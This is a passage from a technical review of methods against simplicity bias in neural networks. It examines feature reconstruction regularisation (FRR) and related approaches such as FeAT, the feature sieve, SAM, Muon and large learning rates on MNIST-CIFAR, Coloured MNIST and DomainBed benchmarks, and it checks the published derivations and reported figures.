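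Training has two stages after ordinary ERM:

1. FRR-L freezes the backbone and fits a new head with the penalty, using the original training data. Unlike DFR, it needs no balanced data.
2. FRR-FLFT ("fixed linear fine-tuning") freezes that head and trains the backbone, again with the penalty.

The head is frozen because a network can also reduce the penalty by making its representation poorer. If the backbone stopped encoding shape and kept only colour, the scores would be enough to rebuild everything left. With a frozen head that already gives weight to shape, the backbone can instead lower the loss by improving the shape units. Freezing does not rule out the collapse, since the backbone could still hold the shape units at zero, which would make them trivial to rebuild. But those units would then no longer help raise the correct score.

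### Equal weights in the two-feature example

Addepalli and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 that FRR gives a copied feature and an uncopied one the same total weight. As before, the features are x₁ = y + n₁ and x₂ = y + n₂, with independent noise of variance 1/12. Let W₁ and W₂ be the total weights on all copies of each feature, so the score is s = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂.

T rebuilds each unit as a multiple of s. For a copy of x₁, the best multiple leaves an expected squared error of

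E[x₁²] − E[s·x₁]²/E[s²].

Each feature has a mean square of 13/12, and the mean of x₁x₂ is 1 because both features contain y. The covariances of the score with the features are therefore

E[s·x₁] = (13/12)W₁ + W₂
E[s·x₂] = W₁ + (13/12)W₂.

The paper's appendix drops the cross terms and gives only (13/12)W₁ and (13/12)W₂. The proposition is still true with the correct covariances, for which the errors simplify to

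error on x₁: (25/144) · W₂²/E[s²]
error on x₂: (25/144) · W₁²/E[s²],

where E[s²] = (13/12)(W₁² + W₂²) + 2W₁W₂. The feature with less weight has the larger error. If r is the weight of smaller size divided by the other, so that r lies between −1 and 1, the larger error is

(25/144) / ((13/12)(1 + r²) + 2r).

The denominator is largest at r = 1, so equal total weights minimise the larger error, however many copies each feature has. For 26 copies of colour and 4 of shape, the errors are:

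| Head | Error on colour | Error on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0 | 0.160 |
| Maximum margin | 0.003 | 0.123 |
| Equal total weights | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The missing terms affect the size of the errors. By the appendix's formula, the larger error would be 1.08 for a head that uses only colour and 0.82 for one that weights colour and shape equally. The correct values are much smaller because both features follow the label, so T can rebuild about 85% of the mean square of shape from colour alone.

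The remaining error comes entirely from the noise. If the noise has variance v, equal weights leave an error of v/2 and a colour-only head leaves an error of about 2v on shape. Without noise, every head that separates the classes permits a perfect reconstruction, so FRR gives no reason to prefer one over another. Relatedly, Netrapalli notes in the slides on robustness to distribution shift that FRR needs some variation between core and spurious features among examples with the same label, and that the representation must already be fairly diverse.

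Another gap in the proof is that it takes the largest of the units' expected squared errors, whereas the penalty takes the norm for each example and then averages. These can differ because the worst-rebuilt unit can change from one example to the next. The conclusion still holds in this case. Under the max norm, the best reconstruction with x₁ = x₂ sets both to their average, which an equally weighted score provides exactly. Since the two noises have the same distribution, favouring either feature in the reconstruction only increases the average error. One version that Addepalli and colleagues tried on DomainBed is closer to the proof because it averages each unit's error before taking the maximum, although it uses absolute rather than squared errors.

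The result also depends on the two features having the same scale. If a single unit carries colour at five times the scale of shape, squared errors in colour count 25 times as much, and minimising the larger error gives colour five times the influence of shape. A maximum-margin head would give colour 25 times the influence, so FRR reduces the imbalance but, unlike whitening, does not remove it.

In training, FRR competes with cross-entropy, which pulls the head towards the maximum margin. On separable data, however, cross-entropy can approach zero for any head that separates the classes, as long as the weights keep growing. Scaling all the weights equally does not change the FRR penalty, because T can compensate. Even a small λ would therefore eventually determine the balance between the features, but training may stop long before then.

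Addepalli and colleagues simulated the example with 500 points per class. FRR gave both features equal importance and was more accurate under the shift than the maximum-margin classifier. They tuned both methods on validation data that resembled the shifted test data, so the simulation illustrates the proposition but doesn't show that FRR would work without such data.

### A small shift from colour to shape

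On Coloured MNIST, FRR raised accuracy on images with random colours from 59.1% to 64.9%. The output's correlation with colour fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and its correlation with shape rose from 0.61 to 0.65. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the output still followed colour more closely than shape.

Equal weights would not have solved the problem either. Suppose that the random colour contradicts the digit in half the test images and that the network classifies all the others correctly. Under these assumptions, it got about 18% of the contradictory images right with standard training and 30% with FRR. A head with equal weights would, on average, score the two conflicting answers equally and get about half of those images right, for an overall accuracy of 75%. By this rough estimate, FRR closed a little over a third of the accuracy gap between standard training and equal weights.

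### Refitting the head on MNIST-CIFAR-10

The results on MNIST-CIFAR-10 are more informative because the digit and the photograph have separate units. The measure is again accuracy from the photographs alone, with the digit units replaced by their averages. Standard training reached 51.9%. Keeping its backbones frozen, Addepalli and colleagues fitted four new heads:

| How the new head was trained | Accuracy from photographs alone |
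|---|---|
| Original data, cross-entropy | 52.7% |
| Original data, with a full-rank penalty | 52.9% |
| Original data, with FRR (FRR-L) | 59.1% |
| Digits paired with photographs at random | 65.1% |

FRR-L gained 7.2 of the 13.2 points that the last head recovered, or about 55%. The share is 52% when measured from the head refitted with cross-entropy alone. The gain is far larger than FRR-L's standard deviation across runs, which was 0.4 points.

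This is a substantial result for a method whose training data never pair a digit with the wrong photograph. Accuracy elsewhere barely fell. It stayed at 99.9% on complete images and was 96.8% from the digits alone, compared with 97.1% for the head refitted without the penalty.

The full-rank penalty is a control that tests whether FRR helps only by making the weights for different classes more independent. It minimises the distance between WW^T and the identity matrix, which pushes the ten weight vectors to be perpendicular and of equal length. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that it failed because it is too strict, constraining the weights in every direction rather than only those in which the training representations vary. A simpler possible explanation is that ten perpendicular weight vectors fit easily within the 512 digit units, so a head could satisfy the penalty without using the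 photographs at all. The control therefore rules out independence of the weights as the cause of FRR's benefit, but not other ways of making the head use the photographs.

### Training the backbone with the head frozen

For the second stage, Addepalli and colleagues varied the starting head, the loss and the layers that they trained. Each combination ran for 20 epochs on the original data, and the figures again show accuracy from the photographs alone:

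| Further training | From the ordinary refitted head (52.7%) | From the FRR-L head (59.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all layers | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| Cross-entropy, backbones only | 53.7% | 63.7% |
| With FRR, all layers | 54.1% | 62.1% |
| With FRR, backbones only | 60.0% | 68.1% |

The full method, in the bottom right cell, gained 16.2 points over standard training. Starting from the FRR-L head helped in every row. With this start, even cross-entropy alone improved the photograph units, presumably because the head gave them more weight and so passed more gradient back to them.

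Freezing the head helped most when the penalty was in use, adding about 6 points whichever head training started from. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that a network free to change every layer may satisfy the penalty by encoding fewer complex features. The table is consistent with this, but there was no outright collapse, since training all layers with FRR still raised accuracy from 59.1% to 62.1%. Training a fresh head on that backbone could have shown whether its photograph features had become worse, but Addepalli and colleagues ran this check only on the network from the full method.

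There, a fresh head fitted with randomly paired digits reached 77.4%, up from 65.1% on the original backbones, so the second stage improved the features themselves and not just how the head used them. A network trained with random digits from the start reached 88.5%. Measured against that network, the gap that no new head could recover shrank from 23.4 to 11.2 points. The frozen head still left 9.2 points unused on the better backbone.

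With the full method, the network used the photographs more, and its accuracy from the digits alone also rose, from 97.4% with standard training to 99.5%. But the averaging test never presents a conflicting digit, so the gains might be smaller on Shah and colleagues' randomisation test.

### Other explanations for the gains

The replication account predicts that a head trained to disregard copies will use the complex feature more, and the head did so on both datasets. But FRR could have this effect even if both features had the same number of copies. On MNIST-CIFAR-10, the digit and the photograph have 512 units each, and the max norm penalises whichever unit is hardest to reconstruct. That is probably a photograph unit, because photographs of the same class vary more than digits do and the original scores depend less on the photographs. FRR would then push the head towards the photographs.

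Gradient starvation is another possible explanation for the second stage. Standard training already classifies 99.8% of the complete test images correctly, so cross-entropy gives the photograph backbone little gradient. The reconstruction error can remain large, so the penalty keeps supplying one. The backbone can reduce this error by making its units vary more with the class and less with the individual photograph, which would also make them more useful for classification. This is consistent with the 7.3-point gain from training the backbones with FRR under an ordinary head with fixed weights.

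Other changes to head training, not motivated by feature replication, also reduce simplicity bias. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, studied pretrained networks that learn a new task by first fitting a head to the frozen backbone and then fine-tuning all layers. Their experiments also paired CIFAR-10 photographs with MNIST digits. The digit matched the photograph's class in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images, and the pairing was random at test time.

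Trivedi and colleagues tried three changes to the first step. Two perturb the training inputs to the head, one to make its predictions uncertain and the other to change its predictions as much as possible. The third averages the weights of several heads. They report that these variants reduced reliance on the digits. Their networks and training differ too much from those of Addepalli and colleagues to compare the size of the gains, but the results show that FRR's success is not enough to establish copies as the cause.

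Not every penalty helps, however. On the original two-class MNIST-CIFAR, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) tested a penalty that favours simpler functions. Accuracy with randomised digits was about 48%, close to chance, with or without the penalty. Randomising the photographs had almost no effect on accuracy. This is unsurprising for such a penalty, and the paper presents the dataset as a likely failure case. The remaining alternatives to the replication account are penalties that make a head use more of the available features.

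Such penalties also cannot identify the core feature. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) argues that regularisers and architectures cannot ensure generalisation to arbitrary shifts without information beyond ordinary training data. FRR hedges by making the network use both the digit and the photograph, since either might fail. It could also make the head use irrelevant features. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test FRR on representations with many such features, and they recommend first training the backbone on the task with ERM.

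FRR also appears to predate the replication hypothesis. In an abstract on Google's research site, apparently written before the first full version of the paper, Addepalli and colleagues present FRR without mentioning replicated features. They argue that a refitted head selects only a few of the simplest features even when the representation is diverse, and they report gains of up to 12% on synthetic data. The abstracts of the first full version and the ICLR 2023 version add the replication hypothesis and raise the maximum reported gain to 15%. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient and Effective Algorithms for Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli still pairs the hypothesis with FRR. No independent group appears to have published a reproduction of the FRR experiments.

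Of these experiments, only the simulated example varies the number of copies while holding everything else fixed. Duplicating the photograph units on MNIST-CIFAR-10, as described above, would also test FRR. If the replication account is right, the duplicates should change an ordinary head but barely affect an FRR head with the max norm, so FRR's advantage should shrink. If the ordinary head barely changed, FRR's gains would need another explanation.

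## Training the backbone to learn more features

The second stage of FRR (FRR-FLFT) raised a fresh head's accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, which a faulty linear head alone cannot explain. If the head were the only problem, training the backbone differently would add little once every backbone had a new head fitted to balanced data. However, Izmailov and colleagues found roughly this for robust training methods such as group DRO. Several other methods also try to make the backbone learn more features. Many of their results are for complete networks, which can't show whether the backbone improved or the network made better use of the same backbone, so results from refitted heads and probes are more informative.

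### Learning core and spurious features together

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to explain how standard training can learn core features and still fail under distribution shift. Each of their examples contains a core and a spurious feature, both linear. The core feature has the wrong sign for the label in a fixed share α of the examples. For the spurious feature this share, β, varies between training environments, which are separate sources of data. The network has one hidden layer with fixed output weights. Their theorem covers the version of this network without a nonlinearity and assumes that α is larger than the average β. Both features then gain weight, but the spurious one gains more at every step.

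Their example uses the same values as Coloured MNIST, with α = 0.25 for the digit's shape and β = 0.1 and 0.2 for colour in the two environments. The first gradient step is proportional to 1 − 2α = 0.5 for shape and to 1 − 2 · 0.15 = 0.7 for colour. With unlimited data, the contributions to the score settle at log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for shape and log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for colour. The network learns both features but follows colour whenever they disagree, because colour predicts the training labels more reliably. The complexity of the features does not affect this result.

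Chen and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of why last-layer retraining works, but it is only a partial explanation. In the linear network, gradient descent changes every hidden unit by the same amounts, apart from sign. All the units therefore acquire the same mixture of colour and shape, and a new head could separate the two only through small random differences in the initial weights. Retraining works well only if different units also contain the features in different proportions, as they did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations.

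A second group of results concerns invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Chen and colleagues analyse a version that adds a penalty, which is zero when no rescaling of the scores would lower the loss in any training environment. They prove that a network trained from scratch under a very strong penalty learns neither the core feature nor the spurious one. After enough standard training, the penalty strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if the network has barely learned the core feature during standard training, the penalty weakens it further. The quality of the features learned beforehand therefore limits what IRM can achieve.

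### Training on what the network gets wrong

To remove this limit, Chen and colleagues developed Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), which works in rounds:

1. Train the network, then split the training data into examples it classifies correctly and examples it gets wrong.
2. Attach a new random head and train it together with the backbone, minimising the largest loss on any of the sets to be learned. These are the full training set and the sets of errors from earlier rounds.
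3. In the same step, keep the loss of the earlier heads low on the examples they classified correctly, so that the backbone does not lose the features they use.
4. Stop when a round finds nothing new, and average the heads.

If the first network relies on colour, it misclassifies the images whose colour is unusual for their class. A head that reversed the colour rule would fit those images but fail on the full training set, so the second round favours learning shape. The experiments used a lighter version of the method that stores only the latest split and head.

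On Coloured MNIST, Chen and colleagues froze each backbone and trained a head on it with IRM. Test accuracy was 59.8% on a backbone from standard training and 70.6% on one from FeAT, close to the 72.0% they give as the upper limit. With a head trained by ERM, the figures were only 12.4% and 17.3%. FeAT had improved the backbone's features, but the ERM head still relied on colour.

However, part of the 10.8-point gain is possible without a new method. When Chen and colleagues also let IRM update the backbone produced by standard training, accuracy reached 67.3%. They had also stopped standard training after the equivalent of one FeAT round to prevent overfitting, but ran FeAT for two. Test accuracy can depend heavily on the number of rounds. A third round lowered FeAT's from 70.6% to 10.1%, about what a network that relies on colour would score.

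The gains were smaller on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice. The table compares backbones from standard training and from FeAT, first with a new head fitted by DFR and then with further ordinary training:

| Dataset and measure | New head, standard → FeAT | Ordinary training, standard → FeAT |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tissue slides (average accuracy) | 95.1% → 95.3% | 74.3% → 77.8% |
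| CivilComments (worst-group accuracy) | 77.3% → 77.3% | 55.5% → 68.1% |
| FMoW, satellite images (worst-group accuracy) | 42.0% → 43.5% | 33.6% → 33.1% |
| iWildCam (macro F1 score) | 23.2 → 23.5 | 28.2 → 28.5 |
| Amazon reviews (10th-percentile accuracy) | 48.0% → 49.3% | 51.1% → 52.9% |

FeAT never gained more than 1.6 points with a new head, and the gain on FMoW is within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, the 12.6-point gain from FeAT disappears once both backbones have new heads, so that improvement was in how the network used its features. A head trained to predict the spurious attribute did slightly worse on the FeAT backbone (79.6% against 82.2%), so the spurious feature may have become less prominent. The new heads are an imperfect measure on iWildCam and Amazon, where they did worse than ordinary training. Still, the results on these datasets are close to what one would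 expect if the head were the main problem.

### Blocking the features a network finds first

FeAT learns new features from the examples that a network gets wrong, so it has few examples to learn from when the simple feature predicts every label. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming simplicity bias in deep networks using a feature sieve*, instead make the simple feature unavailable. They identify features that the lower layers compute easily and suppress them there, which discourages these layers from producing a representation that already predicts the label. The higher layers then have to use other features for their predictions.

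The feature sieve needs no labels for the spurious feature. Tiwari and Shenoy report a relative gain of 11.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them, and of 3.2% on BAR, where the setting of a photograph is a misleading cue to the action it shows. A relative gain of 11.4% would raise an accuracy of 20% to 22.3%. Both gains were measured on complete networks, so they could come from a richer representation or from the removal of an easy feature that the head would otherwise rely on.

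Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trains networks in successive rounds and projects the gradients away from the top singular directions of the weight matrices, so that training has to find other solutions in later rounds. The top singular directions of a matrix are the perpendicular directions along which it stretches its input most. Yunis found that they become stable earlier in training than the rest. The method requires no special assumptions about the task, loss or architecture.

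To test what the backbone had learned, Yunis took groups of five networks from early and late rounds and fitted probes to their middle layers to decode the content of CIFAR images. Networks from early rounds did substantially worse, which suggests that the projection had forced later networks to learn more about the images. This result is inconsistent with the view that only the head is at fault.

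The benefit did not carry over to a harder comparison, in which Yunis fitted linear probes for data from a different distribution. Groups of networks trained with the projection did not appear to beat groups that differed only in their random starting weights. These random groups did much better than one large network with more weights. Independent training runs evidently learn somewhat different features on such data, although averaging several networks made no difference on Shah and colleagues' slab datasets. Training networks to differ in which images they represent as similar beat random groups in image classification, but Yunis found no version of this that helped in language modelling.

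### Sharpness-aware minimisation

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. It was designed to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights barely affect it. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM also balances how well a network learns different features.

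The effect is easiest to see in the simplified version, where the uphill move changes only the head. Suppose one unit carries colour with a head weight of 2 and another carries shape with a weight of 1. The network has learned colour well, so the loss is more sensitive to the colour weight. The uphill move might lower the colour weight by 1 and the shape weight by 0.2, leaving temporary weights of 1 and 0.8. Each unit's gradient is proportional to its head weight, so shape now learns at 0.8 times the rate of colour instead of 0.5 times.

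The temporary head also changes how much each example counts. An image for which the colour unit is right (+1) and the shape unit is wrong (−1) scores 2 − 1 = 1 with the actual head and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 with the temporary one. Its gradient factor, which is responsible for gradient starvation, therefore rises from 0.27 to 0.45. If colour is wrong and shape is right, the factor falls from 0.73 to 0.55. Training thus gives more weight to images from which the network can still learn shape.

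Springer and colleagues tested both effects on data with one linear feature and one feature shaped like two interlocking spirals. Ordinary gradient descent and simplified SAM both fitted the labels perfectly, but gradient descent learned the spirals poorly. With simplified SAM, the spiral unit became more accurate as ρ increased. Each effect imposed alone brought a similar improvement, and the two together matched simplified SAM.

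For real images, they fitted probes on balanced data, so the results measure which features the backbone contains. They used ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18s for CelebA and Waterbirds, and small fully connected networks trained from scratch for MNIST-CIFAR.

| Dataset | Feature to decode | Error, gradient descent | Error, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
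| Waterbirds | Bird | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |

Backbones trained with SAM did better in almost every row, although the difference for the Waterbirds background is within the variation between runs. The largest gain was for gender, the usual spurious feature on CelebA. For the usual core features, hair colour and bird type, the error fell by 2.2 and 3.9 points. These gains are modest, and the choice between features still depends mostly on the head.

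### Optimisers that learn features at the same pace

An optimiser can also balance features by making equally large updates in every direction of a weight matrix. Muon, a recent optimiser, does this by setting all the nonzero singular values of the matrix of proposed weight changes to approximately 1. Whitening similarly equalises the variances of a representation.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* compares the two kinds of learning in two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent from small weights learns directions one at a time, starting with the strongest, and takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a direction of strength s. A simplified Muon learns all directions at the same speed and finishes each in time proportional to √s. If one direction is four times as strong as another, the weaker one takes four times as long to learn as the stronger one with gradient descent, but half as long with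 simplified Muon.

Whether learning more features helps when one of them is spurious depends on which feature is stronger. In the experiment with digits and a spurious pixel, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied on the digit for longer than the one trained with Muon. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better and still learned both features. These are peak accuracies during training, so knowing when to stop would require images without the pixel.

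Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding structure that different inputs share. In another experiment, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all related by the same underlying mapping. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD learned the shared mapping and applied it correctly to the other 35. The network trained with simplified Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest.

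*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about Adam. On synthetic Gaussian clusters, a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient descent learned a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin. With Adam, the network learned a nonlinear boundary closer to the best possible classifier, and it was more accurate on ordinary test data and under some shifts. Adam also generalised better on datasets with spurious correlations. In one of the Muon experiments, however, SGD also beat Adam, so Adam's advantage depends on the data.

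### Large learning rates

The learning rate can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks to 100% training accuracy at different constant learning rates. Depending on the rate, a ResNet-18 scored between 68.3% and 91.5% on unbiased test data for a ten-class version of Coloured MNIST with 2.5% exceptions to the colour rule. On ten-class MNIST-CIFAR with 10% exceptions, the range was 26.2% to 47.5%. Accuracy rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

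Their explanation starts from the phase in which the network has learned only the simple feature. The network then misclassifies the exceptions, and a large learning rate makes all the scores grow quickly. Suppose that 2.5% of the examples in a two-class task are exceptions, and that every ordinary example scores 1 on the correct side and every exception scores 1 on the wrong side. The exceptions then account for about 6% of the total gradient factor. If the scores grow to 5, the factor for ordinary examples shrinks to almost nothing and the exceptions' share rises to about 79%, so training now pushes the network to rely less on colour.

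The shrinking gradients behind gradient starvation thus help the network learn the complex feature here, but only because the training data contain exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy on unbiased data closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. Their results also count against Puli and colleagues' suggestion that large learning rates help by making margins more equal, because on two datasets the average losses on ordinary examples and exceptions were closer together at low learning rates.

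In another set of runs with a ResNet-18, they compared the learning rate with other settings. Each range shows the lowest and highest accuracy on unbiased test data:

| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Weight decay | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% |
| An adaptive version of SAM | 68.7–91.0% | 26.3–34.1% |
| Weight decay at a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 46.9–48.3% |

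SAM helped much less than the learning rate on MNIST-CIFAR, which is consistent with its small effect on the photograph probe. The wide ranges also complicate every comparison between standard training and a new method, since a poorly tuned learning rate can reduce performance by more than most methods improve it.

Part of the effect is in the backbone. Barsbey and colleagues measured how selectively units responded to one class on unbiased images, on a scale where 1 means complete selectivity. Over the range of learning rates, average selectivity rose from 0.38 to 0.63 on Coloured MNIST and from 0.23 to 0.37 on MNIST-CIFAR, so more of the representation had come to follow the core feature. That could mean the backbone learned a better core feature or used more units for the same one. The distinction matters to the replication account, and only fitting a new head to each backbone could settle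 it.

The gain was smaller for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. On CelebA, with gender as the core feature and hair colour as the spurious one, its worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%. With the usual roles, where hair colour is core and gender is spurious, Kirichenko and colleagues gained over 40 points by training a new head on a pretrained ResNet-50. The tasks and networks differ, but this suggests that a pretrained backbone benefits less from a change in how it is trained.

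### Which complex feature to trust

Like FRR, these methods cannot identify the core feature from ordinary training data. The Muon experiments demonstrate this with a test set in which each digit appears with the pixel that belongs to a different digit. The experimenters score the same predictions twice, once with the digit as the correct answer and once with the pixel. No prediction can be right both times, so the two accuracies add up to at most 100%. The digit and the pixel always agree in the training images, so those images provide no basis for choosing between the two scorings.

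Exceptions help only if they are more common for the spurious feature. In Chen and colleagues' version of Coloured MNIST, they are more common for shape, so colour predicts the label better in the pooled data. The only sign that colour is spurious is that its error rate differs between the two environments. IRM can use this difference because it receives the environment labels.

Other methods rely on an assumption instead of this information. The feature sieve assumes that the easily computed feature is the harmful one. This would be wrong for the watermark in Marty and colleagues' work, which is spurious but takes many examples to learn. A backbone trained to learn more features would probably learn the watermark sooner. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some features should not be learned at all.

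SAM made both gender and hair colour easier to decode on CelebA, so the same backbone could be used with a head for either task, given balanced data.

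## What DomainBed results show

The researchers chose the simple and complex features themselves in the experiments on coloured and stacked images. Addepalli and colleagues used the DomainBed benchmark to test whether FRR also helps with ordinary images. Rosenfeld and colleagues took their datasets from the same benchmark.

### The protocol and the datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Earlier papers had compared methods using different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Some did not explain how they chose them, so they may have used the test data. In DomainBed, each dataset consists of several domains with the same classes, and every method goes through the same steps:

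1. Hold out one domain for testing.
2. Train on 80% of the images from each remaining domain, using 20 random combinations of hyperparameters.
3. Keep the network that is most accurate on the other 20% of those domains' images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
5. Repeat with each domain held out in turn, and average the results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Five of their seven datasets matter here, and on these training starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

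| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Photographs from four existing datasets |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product images, real-world images |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | Wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real-world images, sketches |

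The other two are Rotated MNIST and a version of Coloured MNIST.

No method clearly beat standard training (ERM). Across all seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best of eight other methods averaged 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried two other rules for choosing hyperparameters, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three. Their ERM outperformed the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspect that a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning explain this, and they note that other methods might improve with the same care. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

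### FRR's gains by dataset

Addepalli and colleagues report these accuracies on the held-out domains, in per cent:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM, then FRR-L (head only) | 85.7 | 76.6 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 44.2 | 65.7 |
| ERM, then both FRR stages | 87.5 | 77.6 | 69.4 | 54.1 | 45.1 | 66.8 |
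| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with FRR | 89.2 | 80.0 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 46.2 | 67.9 |

With both stages, FRR outperformed ERM by 8.0 points on TerraIncognita, 4.2 on DomainNet, 2.9 on OfficeHome, 2.0 on PACS and only 0.1 on VLCS. Addepalli and colleagues swap the two largest gains in their text, reporting 8% for DomainNet and 5% for TerraIncognita. They cite these gains as evidence that FRR scales to larger datasets, but the largest gain was on TerraIncognita, which has less than a twentieth as many images as DomainNet.

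The new head alone accounts for 7.6 of the 8.0 points gained on TerraIncognita but only 0.2 of the 2.0 on PACS, and it lowered accuracy on VLCS by 0.9 points. Its average gain of 2.4 points is much smaller than the 10 to 15 points Rosenfeld and colleagues gained in their "cheating" comparison, which used the test domain to fit the new head. FRR-L therefore seems to recover only a small part of the gain a linear head could achieve on these backbones.

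SWAD, the strongest baseline in the table, averages the network's weights from every training step between the point where the validation loss first stops falling and the point where it has clearly risen again. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) designed it to find flat regions of the loss, the same aim as SAM. They prove an upper bound on the error in a new domain that depends partly on how flat the loss is near the final weights. The bound also includes a term for the difference between the domains, which averaging the weights does not reduce.

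SWAD raised ERM's average by 3.6 points, about as much as FRR did, although it doesn't try to change how the head weights simple and complex features. The size of FRR's gain is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Methods that balance features also don't always help. In the comparison by Cha and colleagues, SAM scored 43.3% on TerraIncognita, 2.8 points below ERM.

Adding FRR to SWAD improved the average by about 0.9 points, with gains on three datasets and losses of 0.3 points on the other two. Without TerraIncognita, the mean gain falls to 0.35 points. The published averages also contain small errors. The last row of the table averages 67.8%, not 67.9%, and the results for the four TerraIncognita cameras average 52.8%, not 53.2%.

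### Training length and tuning

Much of FRR-L's gain on DomainNet may come from longer training. Cha and colleagues found that DomainBed's usual 5,000 steps, less than two passes through the DomainNet training data, were too few for ERM to converge. With 15,000 steps, ERM's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 44.0%. To train FRR-L, Addepalli and colleagues first used ERM, then trained the head for another 5,000 steps and the backbone for another 10,000. FRR-L's accuracy is 3.3 points higher than that of the 5,000-step ERM run, but only 0.2 points higher than that of the 15,000-step run.

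Addepalli and colleagues list the longer run's results in their appendix but use the older results in their main comparison. The next table shows how FRR's gain, in percentage points, depends on the baseline. The first three rows give the gain of ERM followed by both FRR stages, and the last gives the gain from adding FRR to SWAD. The MIRO method keeps the representation close to the pretrained network's.

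| Baseline | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean | Mean without TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original results | +2.0 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +8.0 | +4.2 | +3.44 | +2.30 |
| ERM, rerun with longer training on DomainNet | +3.3 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +6.3 | +1.1 | +2.56 | +1.63 |
| MIRO | +2.1 | −1.4 | −1.1 | +3.7 | +0.8 | +0.82 | +0.10 |
| SWAD | +1.1 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +0.92 | +0.35 |

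The two ERM rows also show how much results can vary between runs of the same method. The rerun used the same number of steps as the original on PACS and TerraIncognita, but scored 1.3 points lower on PACS and 1.7 points higher on TerraIncognita. Several of FRR's smaller gains are within that range.

Tuning is less of a concern than it first appears. Addepalli and colleagues searched over eight random combinations of learning rate, penalty strengths and norm for each test domain, but used "the suggested hyperparameters" for the baselines. But their ERM averages are identical to those that Cha and colleagues credit to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose protocol is to search over 20 combinations. They probably took these numbers from the earlier work, in which case ERM was tuned over more combinations than their own method.

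Accuracy on TerraIncognita is unusually sensitive to hyperparameters. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using images from the test domain, ERM's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. On PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and DomainNet, the same change moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points. They included this rule to see how much better selection might help, not as a valid way to compare methods. Addepalli and colleagues did not use test images for selection, but their largest gain is on TerraIncognita, where changing ERM's hyperparameters can change accuracy by nearly as much.

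Unlike the MNIST-CIFAR-10 experiment, this one also lacks a control in which the head is refitted for the same number of steps without the penalty. Extra training of the head could therefore account for part of the gain. This matters because the search allowed penalty strengths as low as one millionth, at which the penalty might have almost no effect.

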